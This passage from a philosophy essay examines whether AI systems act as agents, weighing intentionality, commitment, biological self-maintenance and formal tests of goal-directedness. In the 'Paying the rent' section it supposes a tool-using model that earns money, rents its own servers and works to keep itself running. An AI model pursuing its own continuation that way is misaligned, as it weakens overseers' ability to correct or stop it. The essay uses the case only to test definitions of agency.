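Timaite and Castelle adopt an account by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, to design it for a purpose and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and whether someone had a right or a duty to do it. These elements need not all belong to the same individual. In a self-driving car, a company designs much of the behaviour while a person sits behind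 the wheel, and people disagree about who is accountable for an accident. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s and found that all six included control, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. They also warn that companies have an incentive to call their products agents, because people may then blame the product.

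On this view, an investigator who wants to know what deleted `notes.txt` should ask who is accountable for the deletion. The user approved the request, an engineer gave the harness permission to delete files, and a company sold the product. People would demand an explanation from them, not from the network's weights. Unlike the other views, this one also recognizes that the text `delete_file` removes a file only because people have set up a system that gives it that power, much as a signature sells a house only where there are property laws.

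However, this view has a serious difficulty as an account of minimal agency. If being an agent meant being treated as one, the people who saw agency in Heider and Simmel's moving triangles could not have been mistaken. A spider also crosses a table in the same way whether or not anyone holds it responsible. Timaite and Castelle could answer that they are only interested in how societies assign agency. That is a reasonable subject, and it matters a great deal to the user who has lost a file, but studying it does not settle whether the system did anything before anyone asked who was to blame.

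## Arguments that such systems never act, and the replies

Some philosophers and biologists would deny that a system acts even if it were a single network trained to pick its own tokens, run its own tools and stop when it had finished, with no hand-written control code. Removing that code would meet the objection that fixed code does the acting, but these critics object for other reasons. They hold that the system's states mean nothing to it, that it never commits itself to what it produces, or that it isn't alive.

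### The thermometer

John Searle distinguished intrinsic from derived intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. Keshet illustrates the distinction with a dog and a thermometer. Someone who sees a dog in a yard thinks that there is a dog there. That thought has intrinsic intentionality because it is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it, and someone who has the thought when there is no dog is mistaken. A thermometer showing 22°C also seems to be about something, but its intentionality is derived from the people who built it and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

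Applied to neural networks, the distinction gives this argument:

1. Something acts only if it has states that are about something for the system itself.
2. A network's states and outputs are about something only because people build, use or interpret them that way.
3. So a network does not act.

The premise that a model's outputs get their meaning from people is plausible for words. The word "cat" in a model's output refers to cats because English speakers use it that way. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) suggest that a language model's intentionality is derived twice, since the model gets it from texts, which got it from the people who wrote them. They count a third step when the model writes out its reasoning and that text shapes its later outputs.

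Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that we can trust our intuitions about Searle's Chinese Room at the scale of a real model. They estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to summarise an essay of 1,750 tokens in 250 tokens. At ten seconds per operation and 40 hours a week, a person would need around 500 million years to do them by hand. This makes the thought experiment weaker evidence that the room doesn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't show that the room does.

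A better reply distinguishes a network's words from its internal states. The thermometer's designer decided what each mark on the scale would mean, but nobody decided what a pattern of activity in the game player would mean. An engineer who wants to know has to run experiments and may get it wrong. If everyone who knew about the program died while it kept running, its network would still give "right" a high value in rooms that lead to a chest. On Dretske's theory, states like these get their content from learning, so they don't need an interpreter.

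Keshet could answer that this content isn't meaningful *for the system*, but the argument then depends on what that phrase means. If it means only that the content doesn't come from interpreters, trained networks plausibly have such content, and the premise about people is doubtful. If it means that the system understands or experiences the content, the premise about people becomes more plausible, but the requirement for action becomes much harder to accept. It would rule out action by any animal that doesn't understand what its own states are about, and the spider may well be such an animal. I can't find a reading that makes both premises secure.

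Keshet also appeals to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can mean anything if only other symbols define them. A model trained on text alone seems to face this problem directly. Newer models also take in images and sound, but Keshet cites studies in which the text dominates and models describe things that aren't in the picture. These errors show that the link to the picture is unreliable, not that there is none. The tool-using model also receives results it didn't write. If `notes.txt` doesn't exist, `read_file` returns an error, whatever the model wrote about the file earlier.

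### Draws and commitments

Keshet's main argument concerns commitment. Someone who promises to do something can later recognise that they kept or broke the promise, and can stand by it or repudiate it. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not committed to anything. Keshet argues:

1. Moral responsibility requires a kind of agency that bears commitments.
2. This kind of agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
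3. Such agency is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The argument's conclusion is about responsibility. To show that language models never act, we would have to add the premise that nothing acts without taking on commitments, but a spider acts without taking on any. As an argument about responsibility, it depends mostly on the claim that models lack intentionality and ownership.

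Keshet supports this claim partly by arguing that random sampling is not authorship. We can test how much the randomness matters by having the code always take the most probable token, so that the same input always leads to the same output.

Keshet's argument also applies to a model that always takes the top token, because Keshet counts this as a sampling strategy and says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism. The argument therefore doesn't rest on randomness. If a model that draws at random and a model that never does are equally incapable of commitment, the reason must be something they share. Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the computation before the sampling step amounts to choosing.

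Keshet also points to training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of human text without any sampling. This is accurate for the first stage of training. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a later stage in which a model generates several chains of reasoning for one problem and receives rewards according to how they compare, so its own outputs help to set its weights. Next-token prediction is therefore an incomplete account of where the model's outputs come from, although the later stage doesn't give the model commitments.

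Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On their view, a model would have a commitment if some state inside it kept its later outputs in line with a promise, registered any failure and led it to make amends. Keshet replies that equivalence in inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states are meaningful for it or that it owns what it produces. This reply works against someone who judges by behaviour alone, but functionalists also consider how inner states affect one another. To answer them, Keshet would need to show that a system could have all the right internal organisation and still not own its outputs. Keshet asserts this without a separate argument.

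Compatibilists think free will is possible even if everything has a prior cause, provided that actions come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not responsiveness to reasons, govern a model's behaviour. I think behaviour governed by correlations can also respond to reasons. Suppose a user mentions that `notes.txt` is the only copy of a thesis. The model leaves the file alone, does the same when the user words the warning differently, and deletes the file once it learns of a backup. Its outputs then respond to a reason, even if it acquired this pattern from statistics. Keshet adds that a system must recognise reasons as reasons, which brings the dispute back to intrinsic intentionality.

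One of Keshet's examples can be tested. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later, in another context, justify breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. An experimenter could show the model both statements, ask it to resolve the conflict, and check whether its later answers and tool calls fit what it said. Consistent results would be evidence of something that works like a commitment, though Keshet would still deny that the model owned it.

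### The diver and the bacterium

Biological accounts of agency start from living things instead of human reasons. The most precise of them comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), who set three conditions. A system must mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer having to draw the line. It must be an active source of its interaction with those surroundings. And it must regulate the interaction by norms of its own. They test the conditions on five cases:

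| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does it serve the system's own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

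It is hard to say exactly what makes something an active source. A gliding bird uses very little of its own energy, and someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

$S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The system and the environment play the same role in the first two equations, since how each changes depends on both. In the third equation, the system's own state changes one of the conditions, $p$, during a limited time $T$. When the diver jumps, muscle movements change $p$ from standing on rock to falling through air. When someone slips, $p$ also changes, but they don't bring about the change in this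 way.

Their full definition of an agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its coupling with the environment according to norms set by its own viability. "Autonomous" means that the system is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down alone. In a bacterium, the metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane holds the metabolism together, and swimming towards sugar feeds both. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without food.

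If this is the right account of agency, it supports an argument against artificial agents:

1. Something acts only if it sustains itself and regulates its interactions by norms that come from its need to do so.
2. Systems built from neural networks do not sustain themselves, and their norms come from people.
3. So these systems do not act.

Replacing the control code with learned components wouldn't be enough to avoid this conclusion. Barandiaran and colleagues do say that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, is an external constraint on the agent. A hand-written rule that stops the program after five failed tool calls looks like such a constraint. A learned stopping rule might respond more to the state of the whole, but it still wouldn't keep the system in existence.

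Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models. They find that a model isn't an individual, because people maintain it and because it is unclear whether "it" refers to the text being processed, the operations on that text or the hardware. It has no norms of its own, because the measure of error that shaped it came from outside and nothing is at stake for it. It partly meets the condition of being an active source. A prompt has to start it, but its outputs become its next inputs, and adding memory and tools gives it more influence over what happens to it. They conclude that it is an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can converse but carries out operations whose ends others have defined.

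Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This part of their evidence on norms has become weaker, because models that write out their reasoning now often catch an error halfway through and start again. Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that the standard of correctness came from the training and not from the model.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that algorithms can only imitate agency. Organisms manufacture themselves, so their goals come from within, while people always impose an algorithm's goals, however indirectly. Organisms also have no separation between software and hardware. A cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Organisms live in a "large world" of ambiguous, ill-defined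 problems, while an algorithm's world consists of well-defined data.

Jaeger infers that an algorithm acts on someone else's behalf or not at all. But a lawyer who acts on a client's behalf still acts, so serving another's goals doesn't by itself rule out agency. The claim about large worlds is also much weaker now. Jaeger writes that a purely syntactic system has no double meanings, but Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models explain jokes and translate in ways that depend on context. Jaeger could call that mimicry too, but then the claim about large worlds would no longer provide separate evidence, and the argument would rest on self-manufacture and embodiment.

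### Paying the rent

One reply to the biological argument is to look for artificial systems that maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such systems. They say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that an agent's self-sustaining network could consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits as well as chemical reactions.

Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-production. John von Neumann described self-producing patterns in cellular automata, grids whose squares change according to simple rules, and some programs rewrite their own rules as they run. But Jaeger argues that any such simulation would still be isolated from the hardware that runs it, and that mathematical arguments, notably Robert Rosen's, suggest it leaves something out. Jaeger therefore thinks no algorithm can have agency, while the 2009 definition only excludes systems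 that happen not to sustain themselves.

A tool-using model could be set up to support itself. It would do paid work online, rent the servers it runs on, repair its own files and shut down if the money ran out. Its processes would depend on one another and stop if separated, and it would learn to seek out jobs that pay enough to keep it running. Such a system would come close to meeting the 2009 definition. If a company then started paying the bills, the system might no longer be an agent by that definition, even though the network, the harness and every tool call stayed the same.

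A defender can accept this result on the grounds that the system no longer has anything to lose. Or the defender can follow Jaeger and require a system to make its own physical parts, which excludes both versions. But the requirement then looks more like a definition of life than of action.

Goals also may not have to come from survival. A hunger striker who deliberately refuses food is plainly acting. Jaeger treats suicide as a curious exception and explains most other self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. Barandiaran and Almendros give a better answer by arguing that people also sustain an identity made up of habits and projects. The hunger striker sustains an identity as a protester while harming the body. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, similarly traces agency from self-sustaining protocells up to human autonomy.

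But if habits and projects can supply norms, metabolism isn't their only source, and it is less obvious why learned goals couldn't supply them too. On Butlin's view, the game player has a goal because of the rewards it learned from, and it can fail to achieve that goal without being in any danger. So the dispute is mainly about whether action requires self-maintenance. Self-maintenance explains well why food matters to a bacterium, but I see no strong reason to think that something must matter to a system in this way before the system can act.

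van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its accessible history, the range of things it can do and its environment, and its actions and goals must change these factors in turn. What it does has to reflect what it has learned as an individual. They deny that single-celled organisms meet this standard, because the way such an organism responds to light seems to depend on what kind of organism it is and not on its own experience. The bacterium, which is the model agent of the 2009 definition, therefore fails. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but suggested that something like Smallville's architecture, combined with specialised modules, might produce one.

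### Jan and the earthquake

Luciano Floridi agrees with the sceptics that language models understand nothing, but still calls them agents. His *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent: "We have liberated agency from intelligence." Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of a lecture by Floridi, says that these systems act without intention as well. On Davidson's account, something without intentions doesn't act, so the two views conflict unless "act" means something different in each.

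Wong lists Floridi among the writers who simply assume that artificial systems can act. But in earlier work, Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined an agent as a system within an environment that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on it. They accept that this definition does not distinguish a person called Jan from an earthquake.

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause". All the information has to come from an adjective, such as "rational", "moral" or "intelligence-free". These adjectives are multiplying. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium, notes that people now describe machines as multimodal, autonomous and conversational agents.

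Floridi's 2023 paper partly answers the earthquake objection. A sea wave makes a difference to the world, but unlike AI, it can't learn to make a different or better one. Requiring this kind of learning excludes earthquakes and brings Floridi close to Räz, who also requires learning, but it may not exclude enough. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity, but that we can't attribute agency to them. I find this example less convincing than the earthquake, because it isn't obvious that a tentacle exploring a crevice isn't acting.

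Van Lier also argues that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who writes the prompts and checks the results. On this view, the agent is a collaboration that includes an intelligent human, so nobody has yet separated agency from intelligence. This was a reasonable description of ChatGPT in 2023, but like midtended agency, it doesn't cover a system that runs unattended.

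As an alternative, van Lier counts something as an agent if things can be "up to" it. Such an agent follows stable patterns but can always depart from them. Van Lier notes that a language model might seem to fit, since it combines calculated probabilities with random elements. But randomness can't be enough, because an engineer could then end the system's agency by making the code always take the most probable token, and restore it by turning sampling back on. Van Lier leaves open whether language models are agents and asks, among other things, whether they can choose not to respond.

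I think van Lier is right that a definition that counts an earthquake as an agent is too broad to be useful. Floridi's version that adds learning is a more serious candidate for minimal agency, but he doesn't explain why learning should turn an effect into an action. Dretske and Butlin try to explain this, so their accounts better support the claim that something can act without intelligence.

### Acting and answering for it

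A cat that scratches a couch has done something, but as van Lier points out, we don't hold it responsible, because we don't expect it to understand why we are upset. We do hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on a wall. A system can therefore act without being responsible for what it does, so an argument that it isn't responsible may not rule out its agency.

Keshet's points about commitment, ownership and free will are of this kind. The cat probably can't endorse or repudiate its scratching either. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* likewise argues that if a system runs on a table of instructions that it cannot modify, it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour, but the paper still calls the system an artificial agent. The arguments from derived intentionality and from self-maintenance go further. If they succeeded, they would show that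 the system doesn't act and therefore has no actions to be responsible for.

Floridi and Sanders disagree with Keshet about moral agency, which is closely related to responsibility. They hold that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) examines this view alongside the standard account of moral agency. Even if Floridi and Sanders are wrong about moral agency, artificial systems may still be able to act.

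Keshet concludes that designers, deployers, users and institutions remain responsible for what language models produce. Someone could accept this and still say that the tool-using model deleted `notes.txt`, just as we say that a dog chewed a neighbour's sofa even though its owner may have to pay for the damage.

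## Tests that identify agents from behaviour or causal structure

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. A dog's owner takes the intentional stance when she says that the dog chewed the sofa because it wanted attention, and she can do so without knowing anything about its jaw muscles. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict it better from the intentional stance than from the other two. An observer can apply this test without knowing which component carries out the system's outputs.

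Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a mechanism ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the room close to the setting"). The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for a game-playing computer. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that proposes moves and plays well even without the program's search code. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of weights, so it is much shorter to say that the network wants to win.

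But people also take the intentional stance when they shouldn't. Heider and Simmel's film shows only simple shapes moving, yet viewers describe one shape as chasing or bullying another. The shapes have no goals, since the film-makers decided every movement. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, cites more recent research in which superficial features such as physical appearance strongly affected whether people attributed mental states to AI systems. An observer's impression is therefore poor evidence of agency, and several researchers have tried to replace it with a calculation.

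### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which pursues a goal. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device, and $M_g$ their probability if it is an agent. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

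$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its previous move and what is in the square ahead. There are 24 possible combinations of these, and the device can make any of four moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually, but not always, takes a shortest route. $M_d$ is an average over all the devices, and $M_g$ is an average over all the agents.

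In one trial, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of that exact series of moves was about 12 in a million for an agent and 13 in a billion for a device. The odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent, which makes the probability of agency about 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because a device would have been so unlikely to get there.

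The result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The observer strongly favoured the device explanation if agents could have only one goal, but once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, it favoured the agent explanation by an even larger margin. A richer set of devices has the opposite effect. If every possible computer program counts as a device, some devices pursue goals, so the observer can favour the agent explanation only by a limited amount. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

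More seriously, the experimenter could make the triangle follow any series of moves, so a score of 0.999 doesn't show that the triangle had a goal. Heider and Simmel's film likewise doesn't show that a triangle can be a bully. The calculation may correctly detect that something goal-directed produced the path, but it doesn't show whether that was the triangle or the experimenter.

### Changing what an action does

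Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this kind of comparison considers only what a system does, not what it would have done in other circumstances. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. They also point out that when a system has only one choice to make, such as between left and right, any description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

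They define an agent as a system whose policy (its rule for responding to each situation) would change if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

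$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. Now let the experimenter put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It should also switch if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

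A second experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same on both sides, the mouse no longer has reason to adjust to the ice, so it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that draws a causal graph and labels the decision and goal variables. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available policy and can learn about each change.

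The game player can go through the same procedure. In its two-room game, a coin in the first room earns 1 point and a chest in the second earns 10. The causal graph for a single round is a chain, and training adds an arrow that disappears when engineers freeze the weights:

```
one round:   room -> values -> move -> next room -> points
training:    rules of the game -> weights -> values
frozen:      rules of the game    weights -> values
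```

Suppose someone changes the rules so that the coin earns 10 points and the chest earns 1. If training continues, the weights change until the program takes the coin, but if the weights are frozen, the program keeps walking past it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not a frozen learned policy. They treat a thermostat similarly. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning the cooler on in cold weather. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so it counts as an agent if we include the process that created it.

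Butlin, by contrast, holds that a frozen network can still act because of how it learned. Butlin treats that history as a condition for the network's present outputs to count as actions, while Kenton and colleagues treat it as part of the agent. Their test also distinguishes the game player from a second network that learned by imitating recordings of the player's moves, because retraining the imitator on the same recordings produces the same network even if the rules of the game change.

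A frozen language model is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people that their actions now have different consequences. A user can also tell the tool-using model this, for example by writing in the prompt that `read_file` now deletes whatever it opens. If the model then stops calling `read_file`, its behaviour has adapted although its weights haven't changed. Whether its policy has changed depends on whether "policy" means how the model behaves in this conversation or the fixed function from prompts to probabilities, which is still the same.

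### An evaluator and a selector

The objection to network agency is that the network only evaluates and something else selects. Actor-critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning, divides the work in almost exactly this way. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses these estimates to pick an action. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's goal is to get the highest estimate, and the critic's goal is to make its estimates accurate. The critic therefore maximises $-(R-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is its estimate for the chosen action and $R$ is the actual reward. Their algorithm identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, although neither has reward as its goal.

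In the game player, the value network resembles the critic and the `argmax` line resembles the actor. But if small numbers started to earn high rewards, an actor that learns would start choosing the smallest number, while the `argmax` line would still choose the largest. The line therefore fails the test, so the only agent is the network in training, and its goal is accuracy. A thought experiment supports this reading. Suppose a programmer replaces `argmax` with `argmin` but lets Q-learning continue, with some random moves so that the network still learns about every option. A network whose goal was points would learn to give the best move the lowest value, but Q-learning would keep producing accurate values while the program kept losing.

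This seems to confirm the objection, because accuracy is the network's only goal and the code has none. But modelling only the critic as an agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues, who credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with raising this case, call that conclusion incorrect, because the system does try to influence its reward "in an intuitive and practical sense". If they merge the actor and the critic into one node, the graph contains a single agent whose goal is reward.

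Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain that such a merger is legitimate when the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. This means roughly that a change made in the simple model has the same effects as the corresponding change in the detailed model. They argue that the merged model of the actor and critic meets this condition. So a system can have a goal that none of its parts has, and the fact that the value network doesn't pursue points is no evidence that the game player doesn't.

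Jørgensen and colleagues call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs in at least two contexts. They add this condition because anything is a perfect agent for a goal that is always equally satisfied. A stone, for example, does as well as possible at such a goal wherever it lies. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake.

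The test gives a different result for the tool-using model than for the game player if engineers train the model by reward. Suppose that during training they swap two tools, so that `search` opens a file and `read_file` searches. Further training would teach the network to write the other name, because the reward depends on what the call does. The network in training therefore adapts its outputs to their effects, and its goal is reward rather than accuracy. Hand-written code still carries out every call, just as it carries out every move in the game player. By this test, whether a network evaluates or pursues something depends on what training responds to, not on which component executes the outputs.

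### How much a goal helps prediction

*Discovering Agents* sorts things into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead calculate how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it has a certain goal. In their example, some cheese is equally likely to be to the left or to the right of a mouse, which can smell where it is. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who assumes nothing about the mouse gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes can give the right direction a probability of 0.8. The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability:

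$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

For a choice among $n$ options, the general formula is

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right] \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, U(d,s)}$$

where $U(d,s)$ is how well option $d$ serves the goal in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the imagined agent prefers better options. The calculation uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real behaviour best. For a series of decisions, it also takes into account the value of what can happen later.

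MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where a simulated agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it sideways. The score fell towards zero as they added more random moves. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the goal of reaching the target fell, although the agent still played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that something is trying to succeed. The score stayed high when the calculation could search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares.

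The measure always gives a system a score of zero for a goal that its outputs can't affect. If a programmer deletes the line `game.send(move)`, the game player's score for the goal of getting points drops to zero, even though its weights are the same. Execution matters only because something has to connect the output to the goal. It makes no difference whether that something is hand-written code, a muscle or a person who reads the output and presses a button.

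The measure also gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the full 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. In a game with a single move, replacing `argmax` with `argmin` would therefore leave the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

Image classifiers do surprisingly well. Suppose a network sorts photographs into three categories and gets nine out of ten right. With correct labelling as the goal, its score is

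$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.05 - \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.70$$

out of a possible 1.10. Butlin denies that such a network acts, because its answers don't affect what it has to classify next. The measure includes no such requirement, since a single decision is enough for a high score. Anyone who agrees with Butlin about classifiers should conclude that goal-directedness of this kind is not sufficient for agency. MacDermott and colleagues themselves describe it as one critical aspect of agency.

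The choice of goal matters even more for language models. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs, so scoring a language model on its own text is uninformative. An investigator has to choose a goal outside the text, such as whether the folder ends up tidy. If they overlook what the model is steering towards, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as a measure of evidence, and a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals. They add that the score reflects behaviour only in the situations the system actually encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in one early move leads them into different parts of the environment.

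### Moving the boundary

All these calculations start with a decision about what is part of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can determine whether a system has agency without such choices. They adapt the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions, and argue that each of them requires the observer to make a choice:

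- An agent has a boundary, but an observer can often draw the boundary in several reasonable places. For a network that learns from reward, it might enclose the random-number generator and every layer, or only the last few layers.
- An agent is the source of its actions, but whether a causal model identifies it as the source depends on which variables the model includes.
- An agent has goals, but we can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
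- An agent adapts, but the observer has to decide which changes count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, and it also never changes.

The table applies the test from *Discovering Agents* to the game player with three boundaries. During training, the two larger boundaries also include the procedure that updates the weights.

| What the boundary encloses | What it outputs | While training continues | With frozen weights |
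|---|---|---|---|
| The `argmax` line | A move | Does not adapt | Does not adapt |
| The network | Three values | Adapts to make its estimates accurate | Does not adapt |
| The network and the control code | A move | Adapts to score more points | Does not adapt its policy, but corrects for disturbances during a game |

The `argmax` line is part of the network's environment if the agent's boundary encloses only the network, but part of how the agent chooses if the boundary also encloses the code. The program is the same either way, so reading the source code can't show which boundary is right.

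Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. Whether a passenger on a train is moving also depends on a frame of reference, but once we have chosen one, the answer is a matter of fact. Likewise, it is a fact that the whole game player adapts to score points during training and that its `argmax` line doesn't. Abel and colleagues also mention that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames. By that standard, we would draw the boundary around the network and its code to predict who wins the game, and around the network alone to predict which numbers it will output.

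One could reply that drawing a different boundary only changes which system we are asking about. Abel and colleagues answer that the other three conditions also depend on a frame, so their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. But the boundary matters most for the objection to network agency, because anyone who says that fixed code selects the outputs has already placed that code outside the candidate agent.

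### Five dimensions

Dung describes agency along five dimensions rather than giving a single verdict. Minimal goal-directedness means a system seeks out certain states in many different situations and tries to keep them when something interferes. A pocket calculator lacks it because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. The other dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The table gives the minimum requirement for each and applies it to two of the examples, each taken together with its code.

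| Dimension | Minimal requirement | Game player | Tool-using model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks and maintains certain states | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Yes, once it is running | Doubtful, since it waits for a request |
| Efficacy | Affects the world without a person's mediation | Low, since its world is virtual | Yes, through its tools |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded whole tasks |
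| Intentionality | Acts for reasons, which may require reflecting on them | No | Open |

In Dung's account, carrying out one's own outputs is part of efficacy, one dimension of agency. Dung discusses people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move only their eyes. They have little or no efficacy, but they are plainly agents who can plan and act for reasons. So on this account, a system that can't execute anything has less agency than it otherwise might, but it may still be an agent, because the only dimension agency requires is minimal goal-directedness.

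Even a language model without tools might then qualify. Dung says the best way to predict a sufficiently complex one is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict on the calculator, which is also accurate and also doesn't maintain anything. The difference may be that we can predict a calculator from arithmetic alone, while nobody can predict a language model from its weights. But if so, the model's agency depends partly on how little we understand it and could shrink as researchers learn more.

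Dung rejects that kind of relativity and holds that minimal goal-directedness is an objective pattern in behaviour, which exists whether or not anyone notices it. His account differs here from *Agents and Devices*, which uses a subjective probability.

### Language models that make plans

If a language model has goals, they should show up as stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but that it remains an open question whether they have robust dispositions to act.

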